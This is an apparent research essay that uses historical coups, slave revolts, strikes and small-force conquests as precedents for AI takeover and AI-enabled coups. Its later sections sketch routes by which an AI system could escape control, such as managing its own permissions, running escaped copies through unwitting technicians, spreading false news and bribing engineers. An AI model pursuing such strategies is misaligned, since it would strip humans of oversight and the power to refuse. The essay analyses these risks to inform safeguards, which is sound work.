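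Napoleon sent a large army in 1802 to take back control. Several of Toussaint's generals joined it, and the French seized Toussaint and shipped him to France, where he died. But the generals then learned that the French were restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. Meanwhile, yellow fever was killing most of the French soldiers, and it killed their commander too. The generals changed sides again, under Jean-Jacques Dessalines. War with Britain cut the French off from reinforcements from May 1803, and Dessalines declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804.

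There were so many causes at work that we cannot tell which ones the rebels needed. Egerton, in *Slaves to the Marketplace*, cautions that he does not regard Saint-Domingue as the model for later slave rebellions, and none of them repeated its result. But Eltis thinks a split in the ruling class generally improved the chances of a revolt on land. A division between governments over slavery could similarly help rebels at sea. *Slave Ship Rebellions*, in La Vie des idées, recounts how at least 19 rebels seized the *Creole*, an American ship carrying slaves along the coast, in 1841 and took it to Nassau in the Bahamas, where Britain had abolished slavery. Nearly all the enslaved people on board went free.

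### Egypt, 1250

The Mamluks' owners had armed them, so they did not have to capture weapons. The name means "owned". Muslim rulers had used slave soldiers since the ninth century, and by the thirteenth, dealers were buying boys, mostly Turkic and from outside the Muslim world, and selling them in Egypt and Syria. The boys converted to Islam and spent years learning to ride and fight. Their owner then freed them and gave them positions in his army, and the most successful received the income from large estates.

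Historians of the Mamluk system, notably David Ayalon, stress that a Mamluk was loyal both to the master who had bought, trained and freed him and to the comrades who had been trained and freed alongside him. Neither loyalty passed automatically to the master's heir.

Sultan al-Salih Ayyub relied on Mamluks because he did not trust his relatives. He bought about a thousand and stationed them on an island in the Nile, where they became known as the Bahriyya. In 1249 the French king Louis IX landed in Egypt with a crusading army, and al-Salih died that November. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, a former slave, hid his death with the help of a eunuch official and the commanders while his son Turanshah travelled to Egypt. The Bahriyya played a leading part in defeating the crusaders, who surrendered with their king in April 1250.

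Turanshah gave posts to his own followers and threatened the senior Mamluks, which left them with little to lose by acting against him. Idi Amin was in a similar position when Obote tried to remove him. The Mamluks killed Turanshah on 2 May 1250. They made Shajar al-Durr sultan, then replaced her with Aybak, a Mamluk officer whom she married. For a time Aybak shared the title with a child from the old royal family, which made the change look less abrupt.

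The victors soon turned on one another. In 1254 Aybak had the Bahriyya's leader killed, and many of its members fled to Syria. Shajar al-Durr had Aybak murdered in 1257 and died violently within weeks. In 1260 Sultan Qutuz defeated a Mongol army at Ayn Jalut. A group that included Baybars, one of the returned exiles, murdered him on the way home, and Baybars took the throne.

But the struggle was nearly always over which Mamluk would rule. Victories over the Mongols and crusaders gave the regime prestige, and Baybars added to it by installing a caliph in Cairo after the Mongols had destroyed Baghdad. New slaves kept arriving to replace the men who died. The system lasted until the Ottomans, who had much better artillery, conquered Egypt in 1517. A dataset of coups would list many separate successes here, most of them short-lived, but would not show that Mamluks stayed in charge throughout.

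### The Mamluks as a precedent for AI takeover

*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a partly humorous 2025 essay, treats these events as a precedent for an AI takeover. Rulers selected outsiders, trained them for years to be loyal, and gave them more and more of the state's work. The Mamluks then seized power during a succession crisis and later controlled the buying and training of new Mamluks, which the essay likens to AI systems that can copy and improve themselves. It concludes that loyalty at the start does not guarantee loyalty later, and that being better at their jobs than anyone else and staying coordinated in a crisis was enough for the Mamluks to take over, without superhuman intelligence.

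The outline is sound, but the history suggests a different lesson about loyalty. The training seems to have worked in the ways al-Salih cared about, since his Mamluks served him until he died and then went on fighting his war. But they were not loyal to his son. For AI, this points to a narrower danger than training that gradually wears off. A system could be entirely loyal to the person or company that trained it and still be dangerous to their successors, or to everyone else.

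The murders of the 1250s show that the Mamluks were also less united than the essay suggests. The essay says that their children could not inherit their position, but concedes in a footnote that some sons became sultan anyway. This happened often enough that descendants of one Mamluk sultan, Qalawun, held the throne for most of the century after 1279. The essay jokes that nobody thought of export controls on slaves, but popes did ban Christian merchants from supplying Egypt with slaves and war materials, and merchants found ways around the bans.

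The sultans had also had plenty of warning, since Turkish slave soldiers had murdered a caliph as early as 861. But arming slaves did not always lead to a dynasty's overthrow. The Ottoman janissaries, also slave soldiers, deposed several sultans but always replaced them with members of the same family. Nobody seems to have counted how often such armies took power for themselves, so Egypt shows only that it could happen.

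One reader of the essay pointed out that the Mamluks had practical reasons to make Egypt prosper, whereas AI systems that could do all the work themselves would need some other reason to care about people. The Mamluks lived on the harvests and taxes of the people they ruled, so this seems to me the most serious problem with the essay's cheerful ending, which calls Mamluk rule an improvement for civilisation. Another reader wondered whether an AI elite would be one large model or many smaller ones, because if the smaller ones fought one another, people could suffer whichever side won.

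A third reader quoted the historian Peter Turchin, who thinks the regime was very stable internally because its rulers could control the size of the elite by choosing how many slaves to buy. On this view, only an outside army could end the regime, and no outside army would remain after a worldwide AI takeover.

The takeover also only replaced one military elite with another. The old royal family descended from Saladin, a Kurdish commander who had himself taken power in Egypt less than 80 years before. Most Egyptians had no say in government before or after the takeover. The case is therefore strong evidence that trusted servants can displace their masters, but it offers much less evidence about whether anyone could disempower a whole population that was trying to govern itself.

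### Labourers or soldiers

Whether slaves had arms, held positions of trust and faced divided masters explains the outcomes in these cases better than their numbers do. About a thousand Mamluks overthrew their rulers, while tens of thousands of rebels in Jamaica failed to. If the same holds for AI, the number of instances a company runs is a poor guide to the danger. Millions of copies that only answer questions, each in a separate conversation, are in some ways like the captives below deck on a slave ship.

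A system that can run programs, use passwords and approve changes to other software is closer to a Mamluk, especially if it also helps guard the company's computers or train its successors. The women on the slave ships fall somewhere in between. Crews underestimated the women and so gave them access to the weapons, and a company could make the same mistake by leaving an apparently harmless system connected to something important.

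Rivalry could push companies towards the Mamluk arrangement. Al-Salih armed slaves because he feared his relatives, and Spain and France armed rebels because they were at war with each other. A company or government that feared a competitor might likewise give AI systems wide permissions it would otherwise think too risky.

A company that owns an AI system has one advantage over al-Salih's son, because it can cancel a password in seconds, while he could not take back his soldiers' horses, training or friendships by giving an order. It keeps this advantage only while it controls the system that checks passwords, so letting an AI system manage its own permissions, or those of other AI systems, would be particularly risky.

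## Strikes and mass refusal to cooperate with usurpers

The Mamluks could do without their sultan, but they depended on the Egyptian peasants who grew their food and paid their taxes. The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of resistance on this kind of dependence in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Soldiers can put a usurper in the president's office overnight, but to govern he also needs clerks who pass on his orders, bankers who release money, workers who keep the electricity running and police who make arrests. Sharp argued that if enough of these people stop obeying, the usurper will lose power even if nobody fights him.

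Non-cooperation can therefore undo a coup that the army has already accepted. But people who might refuse have the same problem as undecided officers. A clerk who stays at home alone loses his job, even if the government might fall were his whole ministry to join him.

### Berlin, March 1920

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men. To comply, the government ordered the Ehrhardt brigade, a volunteer force of 5,000 to 6,000 men stationed near Berlin, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops around the capital, demanded on 10 March that President Friedrich Ebert reverse the order and hold new elections. Ebert refused. Lüttwitz told the brigade to take Berlin and asked Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, to be ready to form a government within two days.

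The brigade set off at about 10 p.m. on Friday 12 March. At 1 a.m. on Saturday the defence minister asked his senior commanders to defend the government, and all but two refused to fire on other soldiers. Most of the cabinet fled at about 6.15 a.m., ten minutes before the brigade reached the city centre. Ebert and the other Social Democratic ministers left behind a call for a general strike.

Kapp declared himself chancellor that morning. The head of the navy backed him, army commands in the east accepted his authority, and most other commanders waited to see what would happen. He met no armed resistance, but several well-known conservatives declined to join his government, and most civil servants refused to work for him.

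The strike began in Berlin on Sunday and had spread across the country by Monday. Up to 12 million people took part, or about 2,000 strikers for each man in the brigade. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity. No newspapers appeared, and army units in the city could communicate only by courier.

Kapp also needed cash to pay his troops. According to the usual account, the central bank would not release any without an authorised signature, and no authorised official would sign. Kapp suggested that the brigade's commander, Hermann Ehrhardt, take the money by force, but Ehrhardt is said to have refused, replying that he was an officer, not a bank robber.

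Kapp promised new elections and threatened strikers with execution, but neither brought people back to work. He gave up on 17 March. Lüttwitz tried to continue as a military dictator, but his commanders deserted him, and he resigned the next day.

The strike probably did the most to defeat Kapp, but it is hard to say how much of it was necessary. Officials and the bank refused to cooperate with him during the same few days, and his government was badly prepared from the start. Politicians in Berlin also offered the plotters an amnesty, which made it easier for them to give up.

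The government could not simply end the strike afterwards. In the Ruhr, an industrial region in the west, some workers formed an army of at least 50,000 and tried to start a revolution. The government sent in troops, including volunteer units much like the one that had just rebelled, and more than 1,000 workers died.

### Algiers, April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, paratroopers seized Algiers for a group of retired French generals led by Maurice Challe. The generals wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algeria's independence. France had about 400,000 soldiers in Algeria, and most were conscripts who wanted to go home.

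On Sunday evening, 23 April, de Gaulle forbade all soldiers to obey the plotters. Conscripts heard him on transistor radios, and many stayed in barracks, delayed messages or disobeyed officers who supported the coup. Pilots flew transport aircraft to France, where the plotters could not use them. On Monday about ten million workers in France went on strike for an hour. Challe surrendered on 26 April.

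The one-hour strike did not deprive the generals of anything they needed, since they did not depend on French factories hour to hour. It mattered mainly because it showed how little support they had at home. The conscripts could do much more damage by disobeying, because Challe needed them to hold Algeria and to keep fighting the insurgents there. Several senior officers in Algeria also declined to join him, so the conscripts' disobedience was only part of the reason he failed.

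### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, attempted a self-coup on 3 December 2024. At about 10.30 p.m. he declared martial law on television, and a decree soon banned all political activity, including parliament's. Police closed the gates of the National Assembly, and special forces arrived by helicopter. But enough members got in, some by climbing the fence, to hold a vote at about 1 a.m., and all 190 present voted to end martial law. Yoon announced at about 4.30 a.m. that he would comply.

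The National Assembly gave the resistance a legal decision to rally around. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so after the Assembly's vote at about 1 a.m., any soldier who kept enforcing martial law was plainly breaking the law.

The several thousand people who gathered outside delayed the soldiers. Some of them blocked military vehicles and helped members of parliament over the fence. Inside, staff piled furniture against the doors. Neither the crowd nor the staff could have stopped special forces who were willing to shoot.

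Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag Assembly members out of the chamber, which he denies, but the soldiers were unwilling and did not do it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

The soldiers' reluctance was probably the most important of the three, since a few hundred determined troops could have emptied the chamber before the vote. But without a vote, their reluctance might only have led to a stand-off. Strikes played no part, because the main trade union federation called one only after Yoon had backed down.

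### Why Myanmar's strikers failed

Myanmar's army arrested the country's elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, on 1 February 2021 and took power. Doctors and nurses walked out within days, followed by teachers, railway staff, bank clerks and civil servants, and a general strike on 22 February closed businesses across the country. Trains stopped running, banks shut and cash became scarce. By May the authorities had suspended more than 125,000 teachers. The junta did not fall as Kapp did, so the success of mass refusal must depend on more than the number of people who take part.

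The generals lasted because they needed the strikers much less than Kapp had. Much of their foreign currency came from offshore natural gas, which foreign companies produced with a small workforce, and the army owned two large business groups. Soldiers and their families often lived in separate compounds, with their own schools and hospitals. Russia and China supplied weapons. Thousands of soldiers and police deserted, but no large unit changed sides.

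The generals were also willing to do great harm. Their forces had killed more than 700 people by mid-April 2021, and the World Bank estimated that the economy shrank by about 18% that year. Strikers lost their wages and sometimes their state housing, and many had to go back to work or leave the country. Others took up arms, so the non-cooperation campaign became part of a civil war. From December 2025 the army held staged elections without Suu Kyi's party, which it had dissolved.

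### The evidence from 323 campaigns

These four cases were not a random sample. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) tried to count such campaigns systematically in *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Their dataset covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%, slightly below RAND's lowest success rate for insurgents.

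*Why Civil Resistance Works*, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, argues that nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones because more people join them, and that broad support makes the people who keep a government in power more likely to abandon it. Someone who would never join a guerrilla band may be willing to stay home from work. Soldiers may also be less willing to shoot unarmed people.

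The 53% figure comes mostly from campaigns against governments that already had a working administration and a loyal police force. It doesn't measure the chance of defeating a new usurper like Kapp, who had neither. A usurper in his first week may be easier to stop, especially if the lawful government can still give orders, as Ebert's and de Gaulle's could.

Alexei Anisin argues that the dataset omits failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, according to the encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule*. He also thinks it overlooks unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars, that helped some revolutions succeed. Chenoweth and Christopher Wiley Shay have since added cases and corrected errors. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) examines how researchers may miss campaigns by looking only where information is easy to find, and uses simulations to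 test how much this could matter.

About 105 of the 323 campaigns were nonviolent, and about 56 of those succeeded. If the dataset missed 50 nonviolent failures, including them would lower the nonviolent success rate to roughly 36%. Lowering it to 26% would take about 110 missing failures, more than all the nonviolent campaigns in the dataset. But the dataset presumably missed many failed rebel groups too, as datasets of insurgencies do, and including those would lower the success rate of violent campaigns.

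Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, pose a more serious challenge. They reanalysed the data and report that some of the book's results were misreported in ways that favoured nonviolence. They also found that the advantage of nonviolence does not survive modest changes to the statistical model, and that omitted causes could explain it. They conclude that the data don't support a strong general advantage for nonviolence, though this doesn't show that nonviolence backfires.

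Chenoweth and Stephan have since defended their position in a working paper, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong" (dated 26 August 2026 and listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*), and the dispute is still open.

Omitted causes seem to be the hardest problem to solve. People choose their methods partly by what they expect to work, so they may strike against governments that need their labour and take up arms against governments that would shoot strikers. Nonviolent campaigns would then succeed more often even if the choice of method made no difference. This problem matters less for studying usurpers, where the question is when non-cooperation works rather than whether it works better than guerrilla war.

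### The 3.5% rule and the recent decline

Chenoweth's research also produced the "3.5% rule", the claim that no government has survived once 3.5% of its population took part in a campaign's largest event. Chenoweth (2024) calls it "a tendency, rather than a law" in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*. The figure describes past campaigns and does not guarantee that a movement reaching 3.5% will win. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached it, and momentum, organisation and leadership probably mattered about as much as size.

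Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most of the protesters were Shia, while the Sunni royal family had recruited its security forces largely from Sunnis, many of them foreigners. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states also sent troops to support the royal family. In South Korea, by contrast, the crowd outside parliament was far smaller than 3.5% of the population, or about 1.8 million people.

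Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful since 2001, according to Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns*. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, summarising Chenoweth's findings at the end of 2020, reports that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab now says that mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated in about 90% of cases since 2010. This figure is not directly comparable with the 34%, because a movement can bring down a president without demanding democracy, or without getting it.

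*Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) reports that youth protests helped bring down governments in Bangladesh in 2024 and in Nepal and Madagascar in 2025. But most of these movements were angrier about corruption and living standards than about democracy, and in Madagascar the army took over. Governments in Kenya, Morocco and Tanzania used force against protesters, and the crackdown in Tanzania killed more than a thousand people.

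Chenoweth has suggested that recent movements are smaller on average and rely too much on street demonstrations at the expense of strikes. If so, part of the decline in their success rate may come from relying on marches, which a government can often wait out, instead of withdrawing something the government needs. Governments have also become better at surveillance, and the two explanations are hard to separate in the data.

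### How much the usurper depends on those who refuse

Kapp depended on strikers and officials for nearly everything, and he lasted less than a week. Challe depended on his conscripts, and Yoon on a few hundred special forces. Myanmar's generals and Bahrain's royal family could do without many of the people who refused. The number of people who refuse therefore seems to matter less than how badly the usurper needs them and how easily he can replace them.

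Two statistical findings fit this explanation but don't prove it. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* notes that Chenoweth and Stephan found nonviolent campaigns just as likely to succeed against repressive governments as against milder ones, possibly because a brutal ruler still needs his workers. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (2026) reports that campaigns made up only of excluded ethnic groups succeed less often than those made up only of privileged ones. Excluded groups usually hold fewer of the posts that a ruler relies on, though they may also face harsher repression.

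A simple model shows how dependence limits what refusal can do. Let h be the share of essential work that people do, with machines doing the rest, and let r be the share of those people who refuse. The work that still gets done is

1 − r × h.

If the usurper needs at least a share m of the work to continue, refusal defeats him only when

r > (1 − m) / h.

Suppose a usurper needs 60% of the work to continue. If people do all of it, he falls once more than 40% of them refuse. If machines do half, more than 80% of the people must refuse before he falls. Once people do 40% or less of the work, he can survive even if all of them refuse.

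In the model, refusal becomes less effective as machines take over more work, and it can stop being enough to defeat usurpers while people still do much of the work. But the model leaves out bottlenecks. A power station may need only 30 operators, but if nobody else can run it, their refusal matters more than that of thousands of clerks. Usurpers also differ in how long they have to hold out, and a government with a year's supply of fuel needs nothing from a fuel company during that year.

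### How AI could replace the people who refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check on power. It focuses mainly on people, such as a president or the head of an AI company, who use AI to seize a country. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. A leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him, and strikes would then have little effect. He could later replace his own supporters too.

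In Seoul, for example, robots that obeyed the president would have emptied the chamber. A government that could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens content. Forethought compares this to oil wealth, which can make governments less accountable. Myanmar's gas revenue had a similar effect.

All of this assumes systems far more capable than those of 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. The paper cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. But it says robots still need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task, and however little they cost, a usurper could not use them to replace workers whose jobs they cannot do, such as repairing power lines.

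The paper proposes that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse orders that would help a coup, and that armies buy from several suppliers so that no single person controls enough machines to take over. It also suggests a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that does not rely on the AI system's own judgement. But a leader who controls the training could remove the refusals, whereas Yoon could not retrain his special forces overnight. The paper acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but suggests that others would be harder for one person to undo.

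They also consider a case in which the plotters' AI systems are secretly misaligned. The coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves. By then the plotters would already have replaced many of the people who could have resisted.

### Whether an AI usurper would need people

An AI system that seized power for itself would need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, as escaped copies would. People supply all of these today. The timings in the table are rough judgements.

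| Need | Who could refuse | How soon refusal would hurt | What would end the need for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Plant operators, repair crews and fuel suppliers | Hours to days, or longer with generators and solar panels on site | Power plants that robots can run, supply and mend |
| Repairs | Data-centre technicians and makers of spare parts | Weeks to months | Robots that can replace parts, and a supply of parts |
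| New chips | Factory engineers and specialised suppliers in several countries | Years | Automated production from raw materials to finished chips |

Cutting off electricity could be the fastest form of refusal. Berlin's strikers cut off the power within days, and a modern data centre would stop once its backup power ran out. But hospitals, water pumps and shops use the same grid, so the strikers would suffer too. An AI system with its own generators and cooling might hold out longer than the people who had cut off its power.

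A strike by chip makers would be far too slow on its own. If 10% of an AI system's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have more than half of them after six years. Cooling systems and power supplies need attention much sooner, so technicians would probably have more influence than chip engineers in the first year. In the longer term, the system's need for new chips may be the hardest to escape, because chip production relies on thousands of specialised suppliers and on skills that few people have.

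Kapp and Yoon both announced what they were doing, but escaped copies of an AI system might rely on technicians who did not know they were working for it and so would have no reason to refuse. Open refusal would also require many people to agree that a takeover had happened, and an AI system that could produce convincing false news might keep them arguing about whether it had.

The system also would not need everyone to cooperate. If 5% of a country's engineers accepted high pay or gave in to threats, that might be enough to keep a few data centres running. A government that sheltered the system could also supply the workers. The eastern German officials who obeyed Kapp were not enough to save him, but he was trying to govern a whole country, and an AI system might at first only need to keep itself running.

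These cases therefore give some support to Carlsmith's reply to Aschenbrenner. Several usurpers had armed force on their side but failed because they depended on people who refused to cooperate. An AI system that still relied on people for power and repairs could be stopped in the same way, if people knew what was happening and were willing to accept the consequences of refusing. That protection would end once robots could repair the power plants, make the chips and build more robots without human help.

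An AI system would not have to build all of this itself. Companies have commercial reasons to automate power plants, warehouses and factories, so people may give up much of their ability to refuse to cooperate before any AI system tries to take power. Under the model above, they could lose it while many still had jobs.

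## Conquests by small outside forces

Kapp failed because the people he needed refused to work for him. The Spaniards who invaded Mexico in 1519 also depended on local people, for food, transport, information and most of their soldiers. But they kept finding allies, because many of the region's peoples hated the Aztecs more than they feared the Spaniards.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses such conquests to argue that an AI system could take over the world without being overwhelmingly stronger than its opponents. Kokotajlo gave Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise a 95% probability, and this argument helps explain how someone could reach such a high figure.

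### Modest advantages, large conquests

His three cases come from the early sixteenth century. The figures are his.

| Leader | Usual or starting force | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Takes the capital in 1521, two years after landing |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 men | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Captures the emperor soon after arriving in 1532; Spanish control is complete by 1572 |
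| Afonso de Albuquerque | About 1,000 Portuguese | Port cities and fleets around the Indian Ocean | Holds a chain of strategic ports by 1513 |

In a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argued against the view that an AI system starting in a laboratory with very little money would need "god-like" powers to take over, because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquerors had no such powers. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many swapped their metal armour for the local cloth kind, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he did.

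Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' other advantage was the strategic and diplomatic skill they had gained from earlier conquests. They succeeded even though they knew little about the places they attacked and were fighting one another. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and according to Macao News, the Portuguese viceroy Francisco de Almeida arrested Albuquerque, his successor.

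In the talk, he describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. An attacker who grows this way never has to defeat everyone at once.

### Mexico, step by step

Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519. His first allies were the Totonacs, who resented paying tribute to the Aztecs. The people of Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never conquered, fought him for several weeks and then joined him.

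The emperor, Moctezuma, received Cortés in the capital, Tenochtitlan, that November. The Spaniards took Moctezuma hostage and gave orders through him for several months. His officials already knew how to collect tribute, so the Spaniards did not have to build an administration. This part of the story relies heavily on Cortés and his companions, who had reason to exaggerate their control.

In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés with a force about twice the size of Cortés's own. Cortés defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. But while he was away, the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards lost hundreds of men as they fled at night.

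The Spaniards took shelter in Tlaxcala, so weakened that their hosts could have destroyed them. Aztec envoys proposed an alliance against the Spaniards, and some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted to accept, but the council decided to keep supporting Cortés. Smallpox then spread through the region and killed the new Aztec emperor, Cuitláhuac, after a few months in power.

By the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army. He had 13 boats, which a Spanish shipbuilder had designed for the lake around Tenochtitlan. The city fell in August. Within three years Pedro de Alvarado was invading Guatemala with an army in which soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities, including Tenochtitlan, far outnumbered the Spaniards.

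A simple model shows why the order of events matters. Suppose there are ten cities, each with a strength of 1, and the stronger side always wins. Newcomers with a strength of 0.5 would lose to any single city. If one city joins them, they have 1.5 and can beat the others one at a time, though any two cities together could stop them. Now suppose each defeated city adds 0.5 to their strength. After two victories they have 2.5, so three cities would have to unite to stop them. After six they have 4.5, and the three remaining cities would lose even if they united.

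The model leaves out the newcomers' losses and assumes that defeated cities stay loyal, though many did not. But it shows that defenders can lose by uniting too late, even if they had enough strength to win for much of the conflict.

### Allies with their own aims

Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* disputes the picture of a handful of Spaniards defeating an empire. Restall argues that indigenous people took part on both sides for their own reasons, and Publishers Weekly's review of the book describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books on the subject and finds that recent historians increasingly agree. One of them, Stefan Rinke, sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. Restall has come to regret the phrase "native allies",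 because local leaders often started the alliances themselves.

Kokotajlo can accept most of this, since he already thinks diplomacy decided the outcome. He estimates that the Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors at the end, so two coalitions of similar size were fighting. The Spaniards' remarkable achievement was to end up in charge of the winning coalition, which makes the case a precedent for a small group gaining control of a large force rather than for a small force defeating a much larger one.

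Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' quarrels in the same way. He answers that cunning was part of the reason, but that it was "mostly other things". One may have been that more Spaniards kept arriving by sea while epidemics killed their local allies. The Tlaxcalans could not threaten Spain, so they had little to bargain with once the Aztecs were gone.

He also suspects that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would not have conquered Mexico. I'm less sure what this would show. Local warriors would have known the languages and politics, but neighbouring cities might have feared them more than strangers who seemed likely to leave.

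### Disease and civil war

According to a SuperSummary study guide, Restall gives five factors that together explain the conquest better than weapons alone, the first of which is epidemic disease. Readers raised the role of disease with Kokotajlo, who added a caveat that small forces could win "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories.

To guard against hindsight, he had also recorded his predictions in *predictions questions about conquistadors* before he began reading. He was 80% confident he would conclude that Cortés had a better than 10% chance of winning without the disease. Afterwards he decided the chance was definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%. Cortés had controlled Mexico through Moctezuma before smallpox arrived, and the disease killed Tlaxcalans too.

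Writing predictions down was a good idea, but the test is weak because he judged the results himself, and a 10% chance would still be compatible with smallpox having made most of the difference. He also used a history by William Prescott, a nineteenth-century writer whose emphasis on heroic Spaniards the historians in Dyck's review are trying to correct.

Disease and civil war had already weakened Peru when Pizarro arrived. An epidemic had helped start a war over the succession, and he met the emperor Atahualpa just after Atahualpa had defeated his brother. Kokotajlo accepts that the epidemic mattered because it helped cause the war, but thinks Pizarro would have done as well against a smaller population that was also at war with itself. That may be right, but it makes the civil war part of the explanation for Pizarro's success.

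Kokotajlo points out that Albuquerque had neither plague nor civil war to help him. But Albuquerque was trying to hold ports, and most people in India never came under Portuguese rule. His success shows that a small force can seize valuable positions without an epidemic, but this is a much smaller achievement than taking over a society.

Bengal supports Kokotajlo's argument better. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000. He had made a secret agreement with one of that army's commanders, Mir Jafar, who held his troops back. Clive then made Mir Jafar ruler of Bengal, and by 1765 the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. No epidemic had killed much of Bengal's population beforehand, though the Mughal empire that once controlled it had been breaking up for decades.

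### When a conquest is complete

Restall calls it a myth that the Spaniards finished their conquests in a few years. An independent Inca state survived at Vilcabamba until 1572, and the last independent Maya kingdom did not fall until 1697. In Guatemala the Kaqchikels, who had initially helped the Spaniards, rebelled twice.

Kokotajlo replies, in a discussion beneath his predictions, that full control matters less than when people lose their last realistic chance to drive the invaders out. If that chance disappears in two years, the conquest has effectively succeeded by then, even if the worst consequences take a century. This seems right to me, especially for AI, because a system might become impossible to remove long before it controlled everything.

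That moment is hard to identify, though. By 1533 Pizarro had killed Atahualpa and entered Cuzco, the Inca capital. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, besieged the city and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. His forces captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. He failed to retake Cuzco, partly because thousands of Andean soldiers fought for the Spaniards. But the Inca still had a chance to expel the Spaniards at least three years after that chance seemed to be gone.

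### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he chose his cases for their success. He had known only about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted similar stories from the same period, and soon found Albuquerque. This is some evidence that the first two were not flukes. But someone searching for successful conquests will miss the many failed attempts.

| Expedition | Force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
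| Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 men | Maya warriors killed around 50 of them, and he died of his wounds |
| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, Atlantic coast of North America, 1526 | About 600 settlers | Hunger and disease ended the colony within months, and about 150 people returned |
| Pánfilo de Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 men on the march inland | Four survivors reached Spanish territory in Mexico eight years later |
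| Pedro de Alvarado, northern Inca lands, 1534–35 | About 500 Spaniards and many enslaved people | Many died in the snow of the Andes, and rival Spaniards had got there first |
| Hernando de Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | More than 600 men and 200 horses | He died, and about half his men reached Mexico |
| King Sebastian of Portugal, Morocco, 1578 | About 17,000 men | He died in battle, and the Moroccans killed or captured nearly all his army |
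| William Walker, Nicaragua, 1855–57 | About 60 men at first | He made himself president, but neighbouring states drove him out |

The Spanish failures involved much the same weapons as the successes, and often the same people. Narváez was the commander Cortés had defeated in 1520. De Soto had fought under Pizarro in Peru, and his own expedition had more than three times as many men as Pizarro's. He used the method that had worked in Peru, seizing chiefs and making their people supply food and porters. But each chief controlled a small area, so de Soto had to start again in the next. The Spaniards had similar trouble in Yucatán, where power was divided among many Maya rulers.

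Attackers therefore seem to have gained most from capturing a ruler where one government controlled a large population and many of its subjects wanted it gone. The world now has nearly 200 states and no single ruler comparable to Atahualpa to capture, which should make this kind of takeover harder. An AI system might still find a similar target in a few companies whose computers most governments and businesses depend on.

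Sebastian's army was not small, and it had a local ally, a deposed sultan who wanted his throne back. But the Moroccans had been fighting the Portuguese since 1415 and had plenty of their own guns, so little about Sebastian's methods could surprise them.

Walker, an American adventurer, began much as Cortés did. One side in a Nicaraguan civil war invited him in. He captured a steamer on Lake Nicaragua, used it to take the city of Granada, and governed through a local president before becoming president himself in 1856. Hundreds of recruits joined him from the United States. But Costa Rica, Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador sent troops against him, and Nicaragua's two parties stopped fighting each other. He had also seized the property of a company that ran steamships across Nicaragua, and its president, Cornelius Vanderbilt, helped Costa Rica cut off Walker's supplies. Walker surrendered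 in 1857, and a Honduran firing squad shot him after another attempt in 1860.

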